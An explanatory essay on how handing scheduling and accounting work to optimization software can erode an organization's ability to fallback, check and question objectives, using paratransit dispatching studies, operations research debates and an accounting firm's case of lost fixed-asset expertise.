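# Whether institutions lose the ability to question objectives after optimization software takes over

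## What does it mean for an institution to lose the ability to question an objective?

Optimization software searches for the plan that scores best on a stated objective within stated constraints. Transit agencies use it to assign riders to vans, parcel carriers to order a driver's stops, and shops and hospitals to fill shifts. People used to do much of this work by hand, which taught them what a good plan looked like. Once the software takes over, they stop practising, and their organization may become unable to tell when the software is wasteful or working toward the wrong goal. The same could happen to people who oversee AI systems that do work those people no longer do themselves.

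An unusually blunt version of this claim comes from paratransit, which provides shared rides booked in advance, mainly for people whose disabilities prevent them from using ordinary buses and trains. The New York consulting firm Transportation Alternatives writes in its article *Tight Schedules, Part 4* that the understanding of what makes such a service efficient "has all but disappeared". The firm also describes itself as the pioneer in documenting that understanding, so it is not a neutral source, though it could still be right.

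### The dispatcher and the finished routes

At a paratransit company in the Los Angeles area around 1999, one employee worked each night to build the next day's routes. *A Task Decomposition Model for Dispatchers in Dynamic Scheduling* (Rahimi, Dessouky and colleagues, 2000) describes the job, based on about thirty hours of observation in the company's dispatch room. The company took about 1,600 trip requests a day, and 900 to 1,000 advance requests might go into the overnight schedule. Mapping software helped, but the employee grouped most of the trips by hand, packing the vans as densely as possible while keeping driving distances down.

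For *SMART Operational Field Test Evaluation*, Shaikh, Underwood and colleagues (1997) interviewed dispatchers at SMART, a transit authority in the Detroit suburbs, around the time it changed software. With the old program, staff had to work out which route and time suited each trip, but the new one placed trips itself. Some dispatchers who had once been schedulers now had finished routes on a screen and spent the day trying to make them work.

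Someone has to write down the night scheduler's job before a program can take it over. The objective function is the formula the software uses to score a plan, such as total vehicle hours. A constraint is a condition every plan must meet. In Los Angeles, for example, the van had to arrive between 5 minutes before and 15 minutes after the agreed pickup time, and the company paid fines for missing that window, up to $100 once the delay passed an hour. A parameter is a number people set in the software, such as the assumed travel speed or the penalty for lateness.

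Operations researchers call the written-down version the dial-a-ride problem. *An Improved Tabu Search Heuristic for Static Dial-A-Ride Problem* (2018) defines it as minimizing total travel cost under four constraints: each vehicle $k$ carries at most $Q_k$ passengers, its route lasts at most $T_k$, each passenger rides for at most $L$, and every stop falls inside its time window.

Small changes to those numbers matter a great deal. *The Dial-a-Ride Problem in Primary Care with Flexible Scheduling* (2021) works through a case in which a direct trip takes 30 minutes, the ride limit $L$ is 45 minutes, and the rider must arrive between 10:45 and 11:00. The pickup has to fall between 10:00 and 10:30, because an earlier pickup would break the ride limit even with a 10:45 arrival, and a later one would miss 11:00 even on a direct trip. If $L$ is cut to 35 minutes, the pickup window shrinks to 10:10–10:30,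 and the van has 5 minutes to spare for collecting other people instead of 15. The program will still return the best plan available, but many of the vans in it will be nearly empty.

*Sequencing Decisions in Paratransit System Design*, by Ned Einstein of Transportation Alternatives, describes agencies that set ride limits so low that sharing becomes almost impossible. Einstein considers this a failure of system design, meaning the choices people make, before the software runs, about what service to offer, to whom, when, and how to price and contract it. His best example is a minivan with two wheelchair positions, one behind the other, and two passengers in wheelchairs whose rides overlap. Because there are enough places for both passengers, no scheduling program will flag a problem. But whichever position the first passenger takes, that passenger will either block the second from boarding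 or be stuck behind the second at the first drop-off. The driver has to unstrap and move someone at the roadside, falls behind schedule, and starts to hurry.

A programmer could add a constraint to rule this out, but only if somebody knew to ask for it, because an optimization model scores only what people have put into it. The Los Angeles company's stated aim was to fill the vans that the regional paratransit program supplied. It also had an even less visible consideration: it passed some trips to leased vans and taxis to keep those drivers available as spare capacity. A program set to maximize use of the supplied vans would stop passing on those trips, and its plan would score better as a result.

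### Three capacities that come apart

"Losing the ability to do the job" can mean at least three things. Fallback capacity is the ability to do the task without the software. Checking capacity is the ability to tell whether the software's output is good by the stated objective. Questioning capacity is the ability to notice that the stated objective, the constraints or the system design is wrong.

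A cyberattack in August 2025 tested the fallback capacity of Maryland's transit agency. The agency said it would honor paratransit trips already on the schedule, but riders could not make new bookings, according to an agency post that WMAR (2025) carried. By August 29 a contractor was taking bookings through an interim call system, according to the Maryland Transit Administration's *Cybersecurity Incident Update* (2025). The Baltimore Banner (2025) reported that one rider's mother called 15 minutes after the lines opened and was 106th in the queue. The agency had a fallback, but it was slow and relied on an outside company. The outage does not show whether anyone at the agency could spot a bad schedule on an ordinary day.

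SMART's dispatchers could still check the software's work. They told Shaikh and colleagues that the new schedules left too little time for loading and travel, that the program did not show how many wheelchairs were on a bus, and that it rejected trips they knew a driver could make. All but one preferred the old system. These complaints concern parameters, missing data and booking errors. Nobody is on record asking whether SMART was pursuing the right goal, but the interviewers did not ask about it, and their questionnaire covers tools, tasks, colleagues and job satisfaction.

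Productivity, which in paratransit means passengers carried per vehicle hour, illustrates the difference between checking and questioning. A manager with good checking capacity can trace a fall in productivity to a bad speed setting, but it takes questioning capacity to notice that productivity has risen because the service now discourages long, awkward trips that some riders badly need.

Questioning an objective doesn't obviously require the other two, either. A rider who has never built a route can see that scoring a service on vehicle hours leaves out the time riders spend waiting. And an excellent scheduler may spend a career packing vans without asking whether that should be the goal. If so, an agency that stops scheduling by hand might lose its fallback but keep its ability to question objectives.

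### Why practice might matter anyway

The case for a link starts with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied operators of industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that automation leaves people to monitor the system and take over when it fails, while removing the practice that both tasks depend on. Knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback. The first people to monitor an automated plant are former manual operators who can rely on their old skills, which their successors will lack. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point about monitoring more sharply, arguing that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

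In the terms above, Bainbridge's argument covers checking and fallback. It extends to questioning only if we also assume that people learn what a service *should* aim at by doing the work.

The idea of tacit knowledge, know-how gained through practice that its holder cannot fully write down, gives that assumption some support. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's stock example is the cyclist who stays upright without being able to explain how. In an example closer to dispatching, Polanyi observes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a textbook list of symptoms is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside, and that a doctor's diagnostic skill keeps growing with experience. Perhaps the night scheduler learns to recognize a bad service in the same way. If so, an agency that ends the practice will stop producing people who can recognize one.

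However, the relevant knowledge may not be tacit. Design knowledge, meaning an understanding of which system design choices govern performance, can also be written down, and in paratransit much of it was. Einstein wrote a three-volume manual on performance and system design for the US Department of Transportation, based on a study that ran from 1978 to 1980. If agencies no longer know what is in the manual, they may have stopped reading it, in which case software is at most an indirect cause. Polanyi would reply that readers still need practice to understand a manual. The wheelchair example does seem to require that practice, but much less of it once someone has explained the example.

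Skill erosion and complacency might both contribute to this loss. Skill erosion is the loss of knowledge or skill, or the failure to develop it, because software does the work. Complacency is assuming, without checking, that a reliable system is working correctly. Each can make the other worse. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, a case study of an accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) warn that workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge the resulting skill erosion.

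### Correcting errors and revising goals

*Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) distinguishes single-loop learning, which means checking results against a goal and correcting errors, from double-loop learning, which means questioning the goal itself. A thermostat set to 68 degrees does single-loop learning when it switches the heat on and off to hold that temperature. It would be doing double-loop learning if it could also evaluate whether 68 degrees was the right setting.

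Single-loop learning, as Argyris and Schon define it, can change an organization's strategies and even the assumptions behind them, but it leaves the organization's values unchanged. A transit agency that discovers its assumed travel speed is wrong and corrects it has done single-loop learning. Double-loop learning begins when the agency asks whether vehicle hours are the right thing to minimize.

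Argyris was pessimistic about how often organizations question their objectives. Information systems, quality controls and audits mostly serve single-loop learning, and a new system can make the deeper problems harder to reach. At one large newspaper, senior managers insisted that a tighter financial information system would reduce their infighting. A year after it was installed, some errors had gone, but the difficult ones were now hidden in the new system. Argyris reports finding the same obstacles to learning in every organization that he and Schon had studied. Software may well entrench a bad goal, but it cannot take away an ability to question goals that an organization never had.

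### The claim in four steps

The full claim is a chain, and it can break at any link:

1. The institution once had questioning capacity.
2. The software removed the practice that sustained it.
3. The capacity then declined.
4. Bad objectives or waste went unnoticed as a result.

Even someone who gives each link an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should put only about 41% on the whole chain.

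Evidence for the original capacity would be records of staff challenging an objective or redesigning a service before the software arrived. Fond memories of skilled dispatchers do not count, because skill at packing vans is different from the ability to question an objective. Evidence that staff no longer practice building routes is the easiest to get, because job descriptions and procedures record who built them, and the SMART evaluation includes such evidence. Data on how often workers override the software's plans would also help, but a low rate might mean that people stopped checking the plans, that the plans were good, or that management forbade changes. At SMART, the customer service staff who booked trips could not override the rule violations that the program flagged, and had to leave those trips to the schedulers.

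The evidence is usually too weak to show that an institution's ability to question an objective has declined. Showing this requires measuring the same ability before and after the software arrives, ideally alongside similar organizations that kept working by hand. The SMART study comes closer than most but still falls well short. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that it was not a full before-and-after design, because part of the authority had switched before the first interviews. Only seven dispatchers took part in both rounds. The study also measured opinion of the software rather than the ability to question its objective. That opinion improved from 5.5 to 4.4 on a scale where 7 is worst, with five people rating the software the first time and eight the second.

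Metaxatos and Pagano argue in *Efficiency and Effectiveness Impacts of a Computer-Assisted Scheduling and Dispatching System Implementation* that evaluators should wait until staff know the system and the organization has finished adapting to it. Skill erosion presumably takes even longer to show, perhaps until the former manual schedulers retire. By then budgets, contractors and laws will have changed too, which makes it harder to tell whether the software caused the erosion.

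To show that waste was going unnoticed, a researcher would have to find a real flaw, show that nobody inside the institution had spotted it, and give some reason to think that the earlier staff would have. Poor service alone is weak evidence, because it can have other causes. In 2023 the US Department of Justice found excessively late, missed and long trips in Maryland's paratransit service. The state's transit agency replied that more funding, higher driver wages and an extra contractor had largely fixed the problem. If so, the cause was mainly a shortage of money and drivers.

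### Three rival explanations

Institutions may never have had the ability to question an objective. Rahimi and colleagues cite a federal training proposal in which industry representatives complained of "chronic and widespread deficiencies" among schedulers and dispatchers when much scheduling was still semi-manual. This casts some doubt on the idea that institutions were more capable before optimization software took over. However, the complaint concerned recovery from delays rather than the choice of objectives, and Rahimi and colleagues thought that complicated software was making matters worse.

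Another possibility is that the institution could once question its objectives, but outsourcing or budget cuts removed that ability. Transportation Alternatives puts much of the blame on outsourcing, because agencies contracted scheduling out to software developers and hired separate companies to run the vans. The people who saw the routes fail were then no longer the people who planned them. This could also happen if schedules were made by hand. To separate this explanation from the software one, researchers could compare agencies that automated scheduling but kept it in-house with agencies that contracted it out without automating.

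The remaining possibility is that staff saw the problem but had no power to act. SMART's dispatchers asked for greater authority over the schedules and complained that management was reluctant to address their concerns. Einstein describes operating companies whose staff are knowledgeable but cannot change the system, and experienced bidders who will not risk proposing a design the agency did not already have in mind. Argyris mentions employees who watched an information system produce errors and let them through while the costs mounted. From the outside, such silence looks the same as ignorance. Private interviews, rejected proposals and old grievance files could show whether staff knew about the problem. If they did, the remedy would be different, since retraining would not help people who already know what is wrong.

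## Why can optimization software not tell its owner that the objective is wrong?

Employees who notice a bad objective may keep quiet about it, but they could in principle speak up. Optimization software could not, because nobody gives it the information it would need. Its task has the general form

$$\text{minimize } f(x) \quad \text{subject to } g_i(x) \le b_i \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,m, \qquad x \in X.$$

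Here $x$ is a plan, such as a set of van routes, and $X$ is the set of plans the program can represent. The objective function $f$ scores each plan, and lower scores are better. Each $g_i$ measures something about the plan, such as how long a passenger rides, and $b_i$ is the limit on that measurement.

Two agencies could have the same trips, vans and limits, but riders who hate waiting at one and don't mind it at the other. If neither agency has included waiting time in $f$, the two programs receive identical inputs and return identical plans. The objective is wrong only for the agency whose riders hate waiting, and nobody could tell from the output which agency that is.

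The objective here has no term for waiting time, so the program will choose a plan that adds any amount of waiting if it saves even a little vehicle time. An objective can also include a term but give it the wrong weight. Suppose one plan uses 4 fewer vehicle hours than another but makes riders a total of 120 minutes later. It scores better if a minute of lateness counts for less than two minutes of vehicle time, and worse if it counts for more. The program calculates the score using whatever weight someone has entered.

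The choice of $X$ is the hardest of these to notice, because a plan outside $X$ never gets a score. In *On the Planning Crisis*, the design theorist Rittel lists the steps of operations research, and the first is to define the "solution space". *Information Systems in Management Science* compares optimization to finding the highest ground in a well-defined region, and argues that techniques for defining the region matter more.

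### Twenty-four trips and one bus

An invented example shows how much can depend on the region. Twelve residents of a housing complex book paratransit trips to the same shopping center, each at a different time. Twelve other people book medical trips. Everyone rides alone, and each trip takes half an hour of vehicle time, including empty driving. That makes 24 trips in 12 vehicle hours, or 2.0 per vehicle hour.

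The agency buys a solver that saves 10% of the hours, so the total drops to 10.8 hours and productivity rises to 2.2. Suppose instead someone at the agency phones the shoppers and offers them a single shared bus run, which takes an hour. The medical trips still take 6 hours, so the total is 7 hours and productivity is 3.4, before any optimization.

The solver could not have proposed the bus because the departure times were inputs, among the limits $b_i$ that every plan in $X$ had to respect. Setting those times is the kind of decision that Einstein means by system design.

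A programmer could turn the departure times into variables, and the solver might then find the shared run. But it would also move the medical trips to whatever hour best fit the van schedule, unless the agency stated how much each rider's choice of time was worth, which it did not have to decide with the old model.

The bus isn't obviously better, either. It saves 5 vehicle hours, or 25 minutes of vehicle time for each of the twelve shoppers, but they lose their choice of when to go. Whether the saving justifies that loss depends on what the service is for. Productivity can't settle this, because it is a contestable goal too. If the agency stopped carrying medical passengers, the shopping bus would give it a productivity of 12.

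### What sensitivity analysis can reveal

Analysts can probe a model with sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input, solve again and see how much the answer moves. For example, if an agency raises its assumed travel speed by 5% and finds that the plan needs two fewer vans, it has a good reason to measure the actual speed.

A shadow price is the gain from loosening a constraint slightly. If $f^*$ is the best score available under the current limits, the shadow price of limit $i$ is

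$$\lambda_i = -\frac{\partial f^*}{\partial b_i}.$$

Suppose the agency in the example has not thought of the bus and needs 12 vehicle hours a day. Its own vans cost \$60 an hour but are available for only 10 hours, so taxis cover the rest at \$90 an hour. The daily bill is $10 \times 60 + 2 \times 90 = 780$ dollars. One more van hour would replace a taxi hour and save \$30, so the shadow price of the van limit is \$30. The shadow price stays at \$30 for the first two extra van hours, then falls to zero because no taxi hours remain to replace.

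A manager who took this as advice would look for two more van hours and save \$60 a day. The shared run, at the same \$60 an hour, cuts the bill to \$420, saving \$360. It also needs only 7 hours, so the 10-hour van limit no longer matters. The \$30 figure was correct, but the limit mattered only because of how the agency had designed the service.

Shadow prices can still lead managers to question a constraint that is in the model. If a strict limit on ride times cost an agency thousands of dollars a week, its managers would probably ask who had set it and why. Routing involves yes-or-no decisions, so analysts often can't calculate this cost as a derivative and instead change the limit and solve again. However, nobody can compute a shadow price for a consideration that the model omits. Shadow prices also measure the effect of small changes, so they can miss a large gain even when the relevant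 quantity is in the model. Letting each shopper leave five minutes later might save almost nothing, while getting all twelve to agree on one departure time saves 5 hours.

### Putting two objectives side by side

People can question weights more easily with a trade-off curve. The analyst caps one objective, minimizes the other, and repeats this with different caps, instead of adding the two into one score. This produces a set of plans to choose from, and in each plan, neither objective can improve without the other getting worse.

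For the shoppers, the two objectives are total vehicle hours and the number of people who lose their choice of time. With all twelve on the bus, the service takes 7 hours. If four of them keep their own trips, it takes 9, and if eight do, it takes 11. With no bus, it takes 12. A manager can use this list to ask whether giving four people their choice back is worth 2 hours of van time, which is easier than naming a weight in advance. The list also shows what weight an existing policy implies. An agency that knows about the bus and still runs twelve separate trips is treating each shopper's choice as worth at least 25 minutes of van time.

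A single weight would have hidden the compromises. If the model adds the same penalty for every shopper who loses a choice, the best plan puts all twelve on the bus when the penalty is below 25 minutes and nobody on it when the penalty is above 25. The plan in which four people keep their own trips is never the best, although it may well be the one the shoppers and the agency would agree on.

But someone had to think to include choice of time on the list. If the agency had plotted vehicle hours against lateness, the curve would have looked just as tidy without showing the shoppers' loss.

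### Is it enough to warn the manager?

Operations researchers have argued about this since at least the 1960s. Churchman (1967), in *Wicked Problems*, took the title phrase from Rittel, who used it for poorly formulated social problems in which many decision makers hold conflicting values. Churchman complained that operations researchers solve the part of a problem they can and leave the rest to a manager. In his view, the whole problem remains dangerous but "no longer shows its teeth before it bites".

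Churchman doubted that it was enough for an honest analyst to tell the manager what the model leaves out. A large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that the analyst has dealt with most of the problem, whatever the analyst says. Churchman's moral principle, that it is wrong to tame part of a wicked problem without taming the whole, goes too far, because under it nobody could schedule a van until they had settled what society owes to disabled people. The editorial ends with a more reasonable question about how far analysts must go to make sure that managers understand what remains unsolved.

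In *The futures of OR*, Pidd (2001) describes how people who believe that a rational analysis has considered everything can conclude that its answer must be correct and label anyone who disagrees as irrational. A dispatcher with a sound objection would then have a hard time getting others to consider it.

In *The Purpose of Mathematical Programming Is Insight, Not Numbers*, Geoffrion (1976) wanted analysts to give managers reasons along with answers. An optimization run produces a solution without explaining why it is best, which Geoffrion thought encouraged a false sense of security. Few if any applications have a single perfect model, so a planner needs to know how the answer changes across a "family of imperfect numerical models" with different assumptions, objectives and data.

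Geoffrion's example was a manufacturer with one plant in California and about 65 possible warehouse sites. The full model had more than 1,400 yes-or-no variables, and its best solution used 24 warehouses. To find out what was driving that number, Geoffrion built a model small enough to solve by hand. It spreads demand evenly over an area $A$ at density $\rho$, with a fixed cost $F$ for each warehouse and an outbound freight rate $t$. The best number of warehouses is then

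$$n^* = \frac{A}{3.05}\left(\frac{\rho t}{F}\right)^{2/3}.$$

More warehouses mean higher fixed costs but shorter deliveries, and $n^*$ is the number at which the two balance. The small model gave about 41 warehouses instead of 24, but it predicted changes in the full model's answer well. When Geoffrion raised the freight rate by 13% in a version that had started at 26 warehouses, the small model predicted 28.2 and the full model gave 28.

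The small model also showed that any number of sites from about 33 to 51 would keep fixed and outbound freight costs within 1% of their minimum. A printout with a single number on it would not reveal this range. If costs are that flat, the company could choose a number for a reason the model omits, such as resilience to a fire at one site, at almost no extra cost.

Mostly, though, Geoffrion's method strengthens the capacity to check answers. In one test, halving every inbound freight rate raised the full model's answer from 24 warehouses to 28, when another small model had predicted almost no change. Geoffrion realized that halving the rates had also halved the differences between them. Subtracting the same amount from every rate, which left those differences unchanged, added only one warehouse. These tests helped explain why the answer was best by the stated objective, but they did not examine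 whether the objective was right.

### Ackoff's charge against the profession

Russell Ackoff helped found academic operations research but came to think it had lost the ability to formulate problems. His *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979) attacked the field's concept of optimization and its pursuit of objectivity. According to extracts in McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), Ackoff dated the decline to the mid-1960s, when academics who had never practised taught most of the courses in American universities. He argued that the field had chosen methods to suit its problems for its first two decades, but now took up problems that suited the available techniques.

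This looks a lot like skill erosion, except that no software had taken over the work. Teachers without practical experience trained students who also had none, and the skill of deciding what to model dropped out of the curriculum. If Ackoff was right, some of the people who write objective functions lost the ability to question objectives before their clients could have lost it.

Ackoff was a disappointed founder, and his verdict was harsh. Pidd, looking back as president of Britain's Operational Research Society, partly agreed with it. He thought Ackoff was right that messy strategic problems needed a different approach, but wrong to imply that heavy mathematics would have little strategic use. Large pricing models later showed that it could be useful. British courses already included projects in real organizations. Practitioners surveyed by a commission of the society for a 1986 report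 described little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques and stressed the political skill needed to get things done. The commission counted anything practitioners called operations research, so it was bound to find variety. Even so, these practitioners do not seem to have mistaken their models for the problems they were working on.

Others defended ordinary practice by arguing that building a model is itself a way of questioning. *It's the Process Not the Product (Most of the Time)* argues that formulating and analyzing a problem may have more far-reaching effects than the particular answer. Writing down an objective at least gives people something definite to dispute. The Los Angeles company passed trips to taxis to keep taxi drivers available, and people would have discussed this habit as soon as a programmer asked about it. Once someone suggests a shared bus, a solver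 can also calculate its cost in seconds. A strange plan can alert people to a bad objective, as it did for parents in Boston when a school bus model produced new start times for their children. In each case a person raises the objection, and the software makes it easier to state or test.

This defense works best while the model is being built. An agency that buys a finished product may never discuss what the objective should be. Even when staff have discussed it, they eventually leave.

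### Methods for deciding what the problem is

Churchman's worry about carving off a piece of a problem is about where to draw the system's boundary. Ulrich, a systems theorist, argues that improvement only has meaning relative to the whole system being considered. In the invented example, the bus is a clear improvement if the system is the van fleet, but it may not be if the system includes the shoppers' day. If the system also includes the housing complex, a weekly grocery stall in the lobby might be better than both the bus and the vans. No method can identify the right boundary, and i2Insights' *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) treats the choice as a question of legitimacy rather than validity, so what matters is who gets to take part in the decision.

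Problem-structuring methods are procedures for debating what the objective should be before anyone optimizes. Mingers and Rosenhead (2011), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, trace them to dissatisfaction with mathematical methods that required everyone to agree on a clear problem first. Participants build simple models using ordinary language and diagrams, while a facilitator guides the process but not the content. In one method, the facilitator interviews people separately, maps each person's beliefs about causes and effects, and merges the maps for discussion.

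Peter Checkland's soft systems methodology assumes that people can legitimately see the same organization as doing different things. Participants write several "root definitions" of the organization. As Pidd explains, each definition names who benefits or suffers, who does the work, what the system transforms into what, the worldview that makes this worth doing, who could shut it down, and which outside constraints it must accept. Participants then work out what activities each definition would require and compare the results.

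Paratransit might be defined as a system that carries eligible riders at the lowest cost per trip, and the shared run succeeds under that definition. It looks dubious if paratransit is instead defined as a system that lets people who can't use ordinary buses decide when to leave home. A definition about keeping residents supplied with food would lead to the grocery stall, which no routing program includes in its $X$.

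Mingers and Rosenhead don't offer these methods as a replacement for optimization. They remark that soft methods couldn't schedule an oil refinery, just as dynamic programming couldn't get a divided group to agree on what to work on. They report that the methods were well established in Britain but virtually absent from American teaching and journals. They suggest a vicious circle in which leading US journals discouraged such papers, so young academics, who needed those journals for tenure, chose other subjects.

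### Does structuring the problem change what people decide?

There is good evidence that people need help identifying their objectives. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, then showed them a master list of 28 possible objectives. The 62 students who correctly completed the exercise marked an average of 13.6 as relevant, but had left 7.6 of those off their own lists. Seventy-one percent had left out at least one of their own top five.

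More time to think did not fix this. In another study, 28 students choosing summer internships had a week to list their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later marked as important. They rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

A ready-made list may persuade people that they care about things they would never have missed, so the real gap is probably smaller. But people do not seem to have given high ratings just to be polite, because a bogus objective that the researchers added scored only 2.9. Bond and colleagues report the same pattern in a case study of executives at the disc-drive company Seagate. None of these people had handed their decision to software. Anyone who writes down an objective, including the skilled schedulers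 of the past, can apparently be expected to leave terms out.

The evidence that structured group work leads to better decisions is weaker. The most relevant experiments concern group model building, in which participants jointly build a simulation of their problem. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* compared 13 groups that had this support with 13 that did not, on the quality of their decisions and their perceptions of the process. Neither set of groups did better in the preliminary results, but the experiment was too small to detect anything except a large effect. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, but researchers disagree about how to test whether it works. Rouwette, Vennix and Felling (2009), in *On Evaluating the Performance of Problem Structuring Methods*, note the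 view that each use of these methods is unique and therefore hard to study, which would also make it hard to show that they work.

A much easier intervention has clearer results. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they saw the names of relevant categories. Challenging people to do better also worked if the researchers warned them that important objectives were missing. An optimization program gives its owner no such warning when it returns a plan.

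## How does expertise disappear after software takes over a task?

Organizations rarely find out what their staff have forgotten while the software is still doing the work. An accounting firm in Northern Europe, which had nearly 1,000 employees and handled accounting for other companies, found out because it switched the software off. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues went there in 2016 to ask about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task a program had done for years, and the researchers made this the subject of their study. They interviewed 16 people, 13 of them at the firm, in 25 interviews.

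### The step nobody knew about

The task was fixed-asset accounting, which records how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. A company's accounts and its tax return can show different amounts for the same asset, and someone has to track the difference. Suppose a client writes off €30,000 of a machine's value in its accounts this year but claims only €20,000 on its tax return, leaving the other €10,000 for a later year. After three years of this, the two sets of figures are €30,000 apart, and if nobody recorded the differences, someone has to go back through three years of entries to explain the gap. The law gave little practical guidance on these differences, so accountants learned mainly by doing the work.

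In 2008 the firm began using a specialized program. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and produced a report that matched the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. These questions, once routine, almost stopped. Sue (all names are pseudonyms), an accountant with 15 years at the firm, recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Mary pasted the program's explanations into replies to the tax office, although the accountants remained legally responsible for the figures. Amy often paid little attention during internal training, because the vendor would build any new tax rule into the program.

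In 2015 the firm's managers withdrew the program because they wanted everyone on one accounting system. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax agency and clients started asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the depreciation differences, because nobody had realized the old program had been doing this. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports.

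*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, explains how this step went missing. The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system, but their requests had little effect, partly because nobody considered them and partly because the accountants could not say what they needed. The people setting up the system left out the allocation function, which they took to be a "luxury feature". One accountant said it was a year before anyone noticed.

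The accountants relearned the work by studying old client files, reverse-engineering the program's spreadsheets, and reading its manual and the tax rules. The firm ran workshops and required them to take outside training. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. So the loss was reversible, but recovery took about two years. It helped that the vendor still understood the task.

### Four loops

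Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of expertise with a causal loop diagram, which shows how quantities affect one another. A plus sign on an arrow means the two quantities it connects move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs counteracts any change, while a loop with an even number amplifies it.

The model starts from the burden of the task. One way to reduce it is to get better at the work, which the researchers call the mindfulness loop:

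$$\text{burden} \xrightarrow{+} \text{careful work} \xrightarrow{+} \text{skill} \xrightarrow{-} \text{burden}$$

Careful work here means paying attention to each step, keeping up with the law, and examining the results before sending them off. It pays off slowly, because skill takes time to build. The reliance loop brings relief immediately:

$$\text{burden} \xrightarrow{+} \text{reliance on software} \xrightarrow{-} \text{burden}$$

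A firm can run both loops together, using the program while its staff keep up their knowledge. But reliance has a side effect, which produces the individual erosion loop:

$$\text{burden} \xrightarrow{+} \text{reliance} \xrightarrow{+} \text{complacency} \xrightarrow{-} \text{careful work} \xrightarrow{+} \text{skill} \xrightarrow{-} \text{burden}$$

The accountants relied on the program, saw no errors, stopped checking its reports and lost their skills. This made the task harder to do without the program, which reinforced their reliance on it.

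The organizational erosion loop reaches the same place through management:

$$\text{reliance} \xrightarrow{+} \text{firm's performance} \xrightarrow{+} \text{management complacency} \xrightarrow{-} \text{enforced training} \xrightarrow{+} \text{careful work}$$

The individual loop then runs through skill and burden back to reliance. The program freed the accountants for other work, so managers saw a gain in efficiency and no sign of harm. They had no business reason to insist on training in a task that was going well.

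The individual loop requires that losing skill made the accountants rely more on the program, which is questionable. Lost skill makes the task harder for someone doing it by hand, but the program did most of it between 2008 and 2015. If the accountants didn't find their work harder, added difficulty can't have pushed them to rely on the program more. Their skills may have declined without the acceleration that a vicious circle implies. The loop could still have operated through difficult cases, for which the accountants turned to the vendor's consultants. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when the skills were lost.

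### Why reliability makes it worse

The program apparently never made a mistake, so the accountants missed the practice they would have got from investigating one every month. Bainbridge had anticipated this problem, suggesting that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because people so rarely have to step in. But Bainbridge opposed adding faults on purpose because operators would stop trusting the system.

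Telling people to watch more closely doesn't help much either. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants sometimes make operators keep a log so that they stay attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mary's pasted replies to the tax office seem to be an example of the same problem in clerical work.

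Bainbridge also described a problem that staff can't fix by paying closer attention. A firm installs a program because it does the job better than the staff, then asks the same staff to judge whether it is doing the job well. They can't follow every calculation at the program's speed, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. That requires knowledge the accountants had gained mainly by doing the calculations. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields three decades after Bainbridge and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. If the accounting firm is typical, greater reliability is unlikely to remove them.

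Accountants could press a key to see the logic behind a step, or extract a spreadsheet showing how the program had reached a particular value, but they rarely did either. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think these explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because the accountants knew they could look things up if they needed to. Another, simpler reason is that people look up an explanation when something puzzles them, and an accountant who has never heard of allocating depreciation differences won't wonder how the program does it.

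Training had a similar weakness. According to Bainbridge, people who get classroom instruction without practical exercises understand little of it and remember less, because they have nothing to connect it to. Amy's attention may therefore have wandered as much because she wasn't doing the work as because of a personal failing. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical.

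The firm relied instead on one expert, a "key user" who attended the vendor's training and was supposed to pass the knowledge on to colleagues. The firm encouraged those colleagues to attend but did not require it, and nobody tested what they had learned. The key user was unhappy about the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost its expert at about the time it began to need one. The decision and the departure may be linked, since the person who knows a program best has a strong reason to object when managers remove it.

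Carol, who ran the center, was highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting and was surprised when an accountant explained that some figures came "from the report". This was complacency more than lost skill, because the firm still employed someone who could have examined the program's reports, but it had not made sure that anyone did.

### Which capacity did the firm lose?

The accountants needed outside consultants, which is good evidence that they had lost fallback capacity, at least for harder cases. They had also lost checking capacity, since they did not notice for months that a whole step was missing from their work. "Lost" may be the wrong word for Amy, one of the accountants. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) report that she had never done this work without the program and so had no manual skill to lose.

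All of this evidence comes from people's memories, and the interviews began after the program was gone. The researchers never tested anyone's skills, and only four employees had experienced the erosion themselves. The accountants also wanted the old functions back, which gave them a reason to emphasize how hard it was to work without them. But the recollections were consistent with one another, and the missing allocations were a real error that outsiders noticed.

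The causal model is less well supported than the account of what happened. The researchers built the model from these interviews and then showed it to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it clear and relevant. Their response shows that the model is plausible to practitioners, but not that its causal links are correct. A better test, which the 2018 paper proposes, would follow similar firms that used the same program, some of which kept it while others dropped it.

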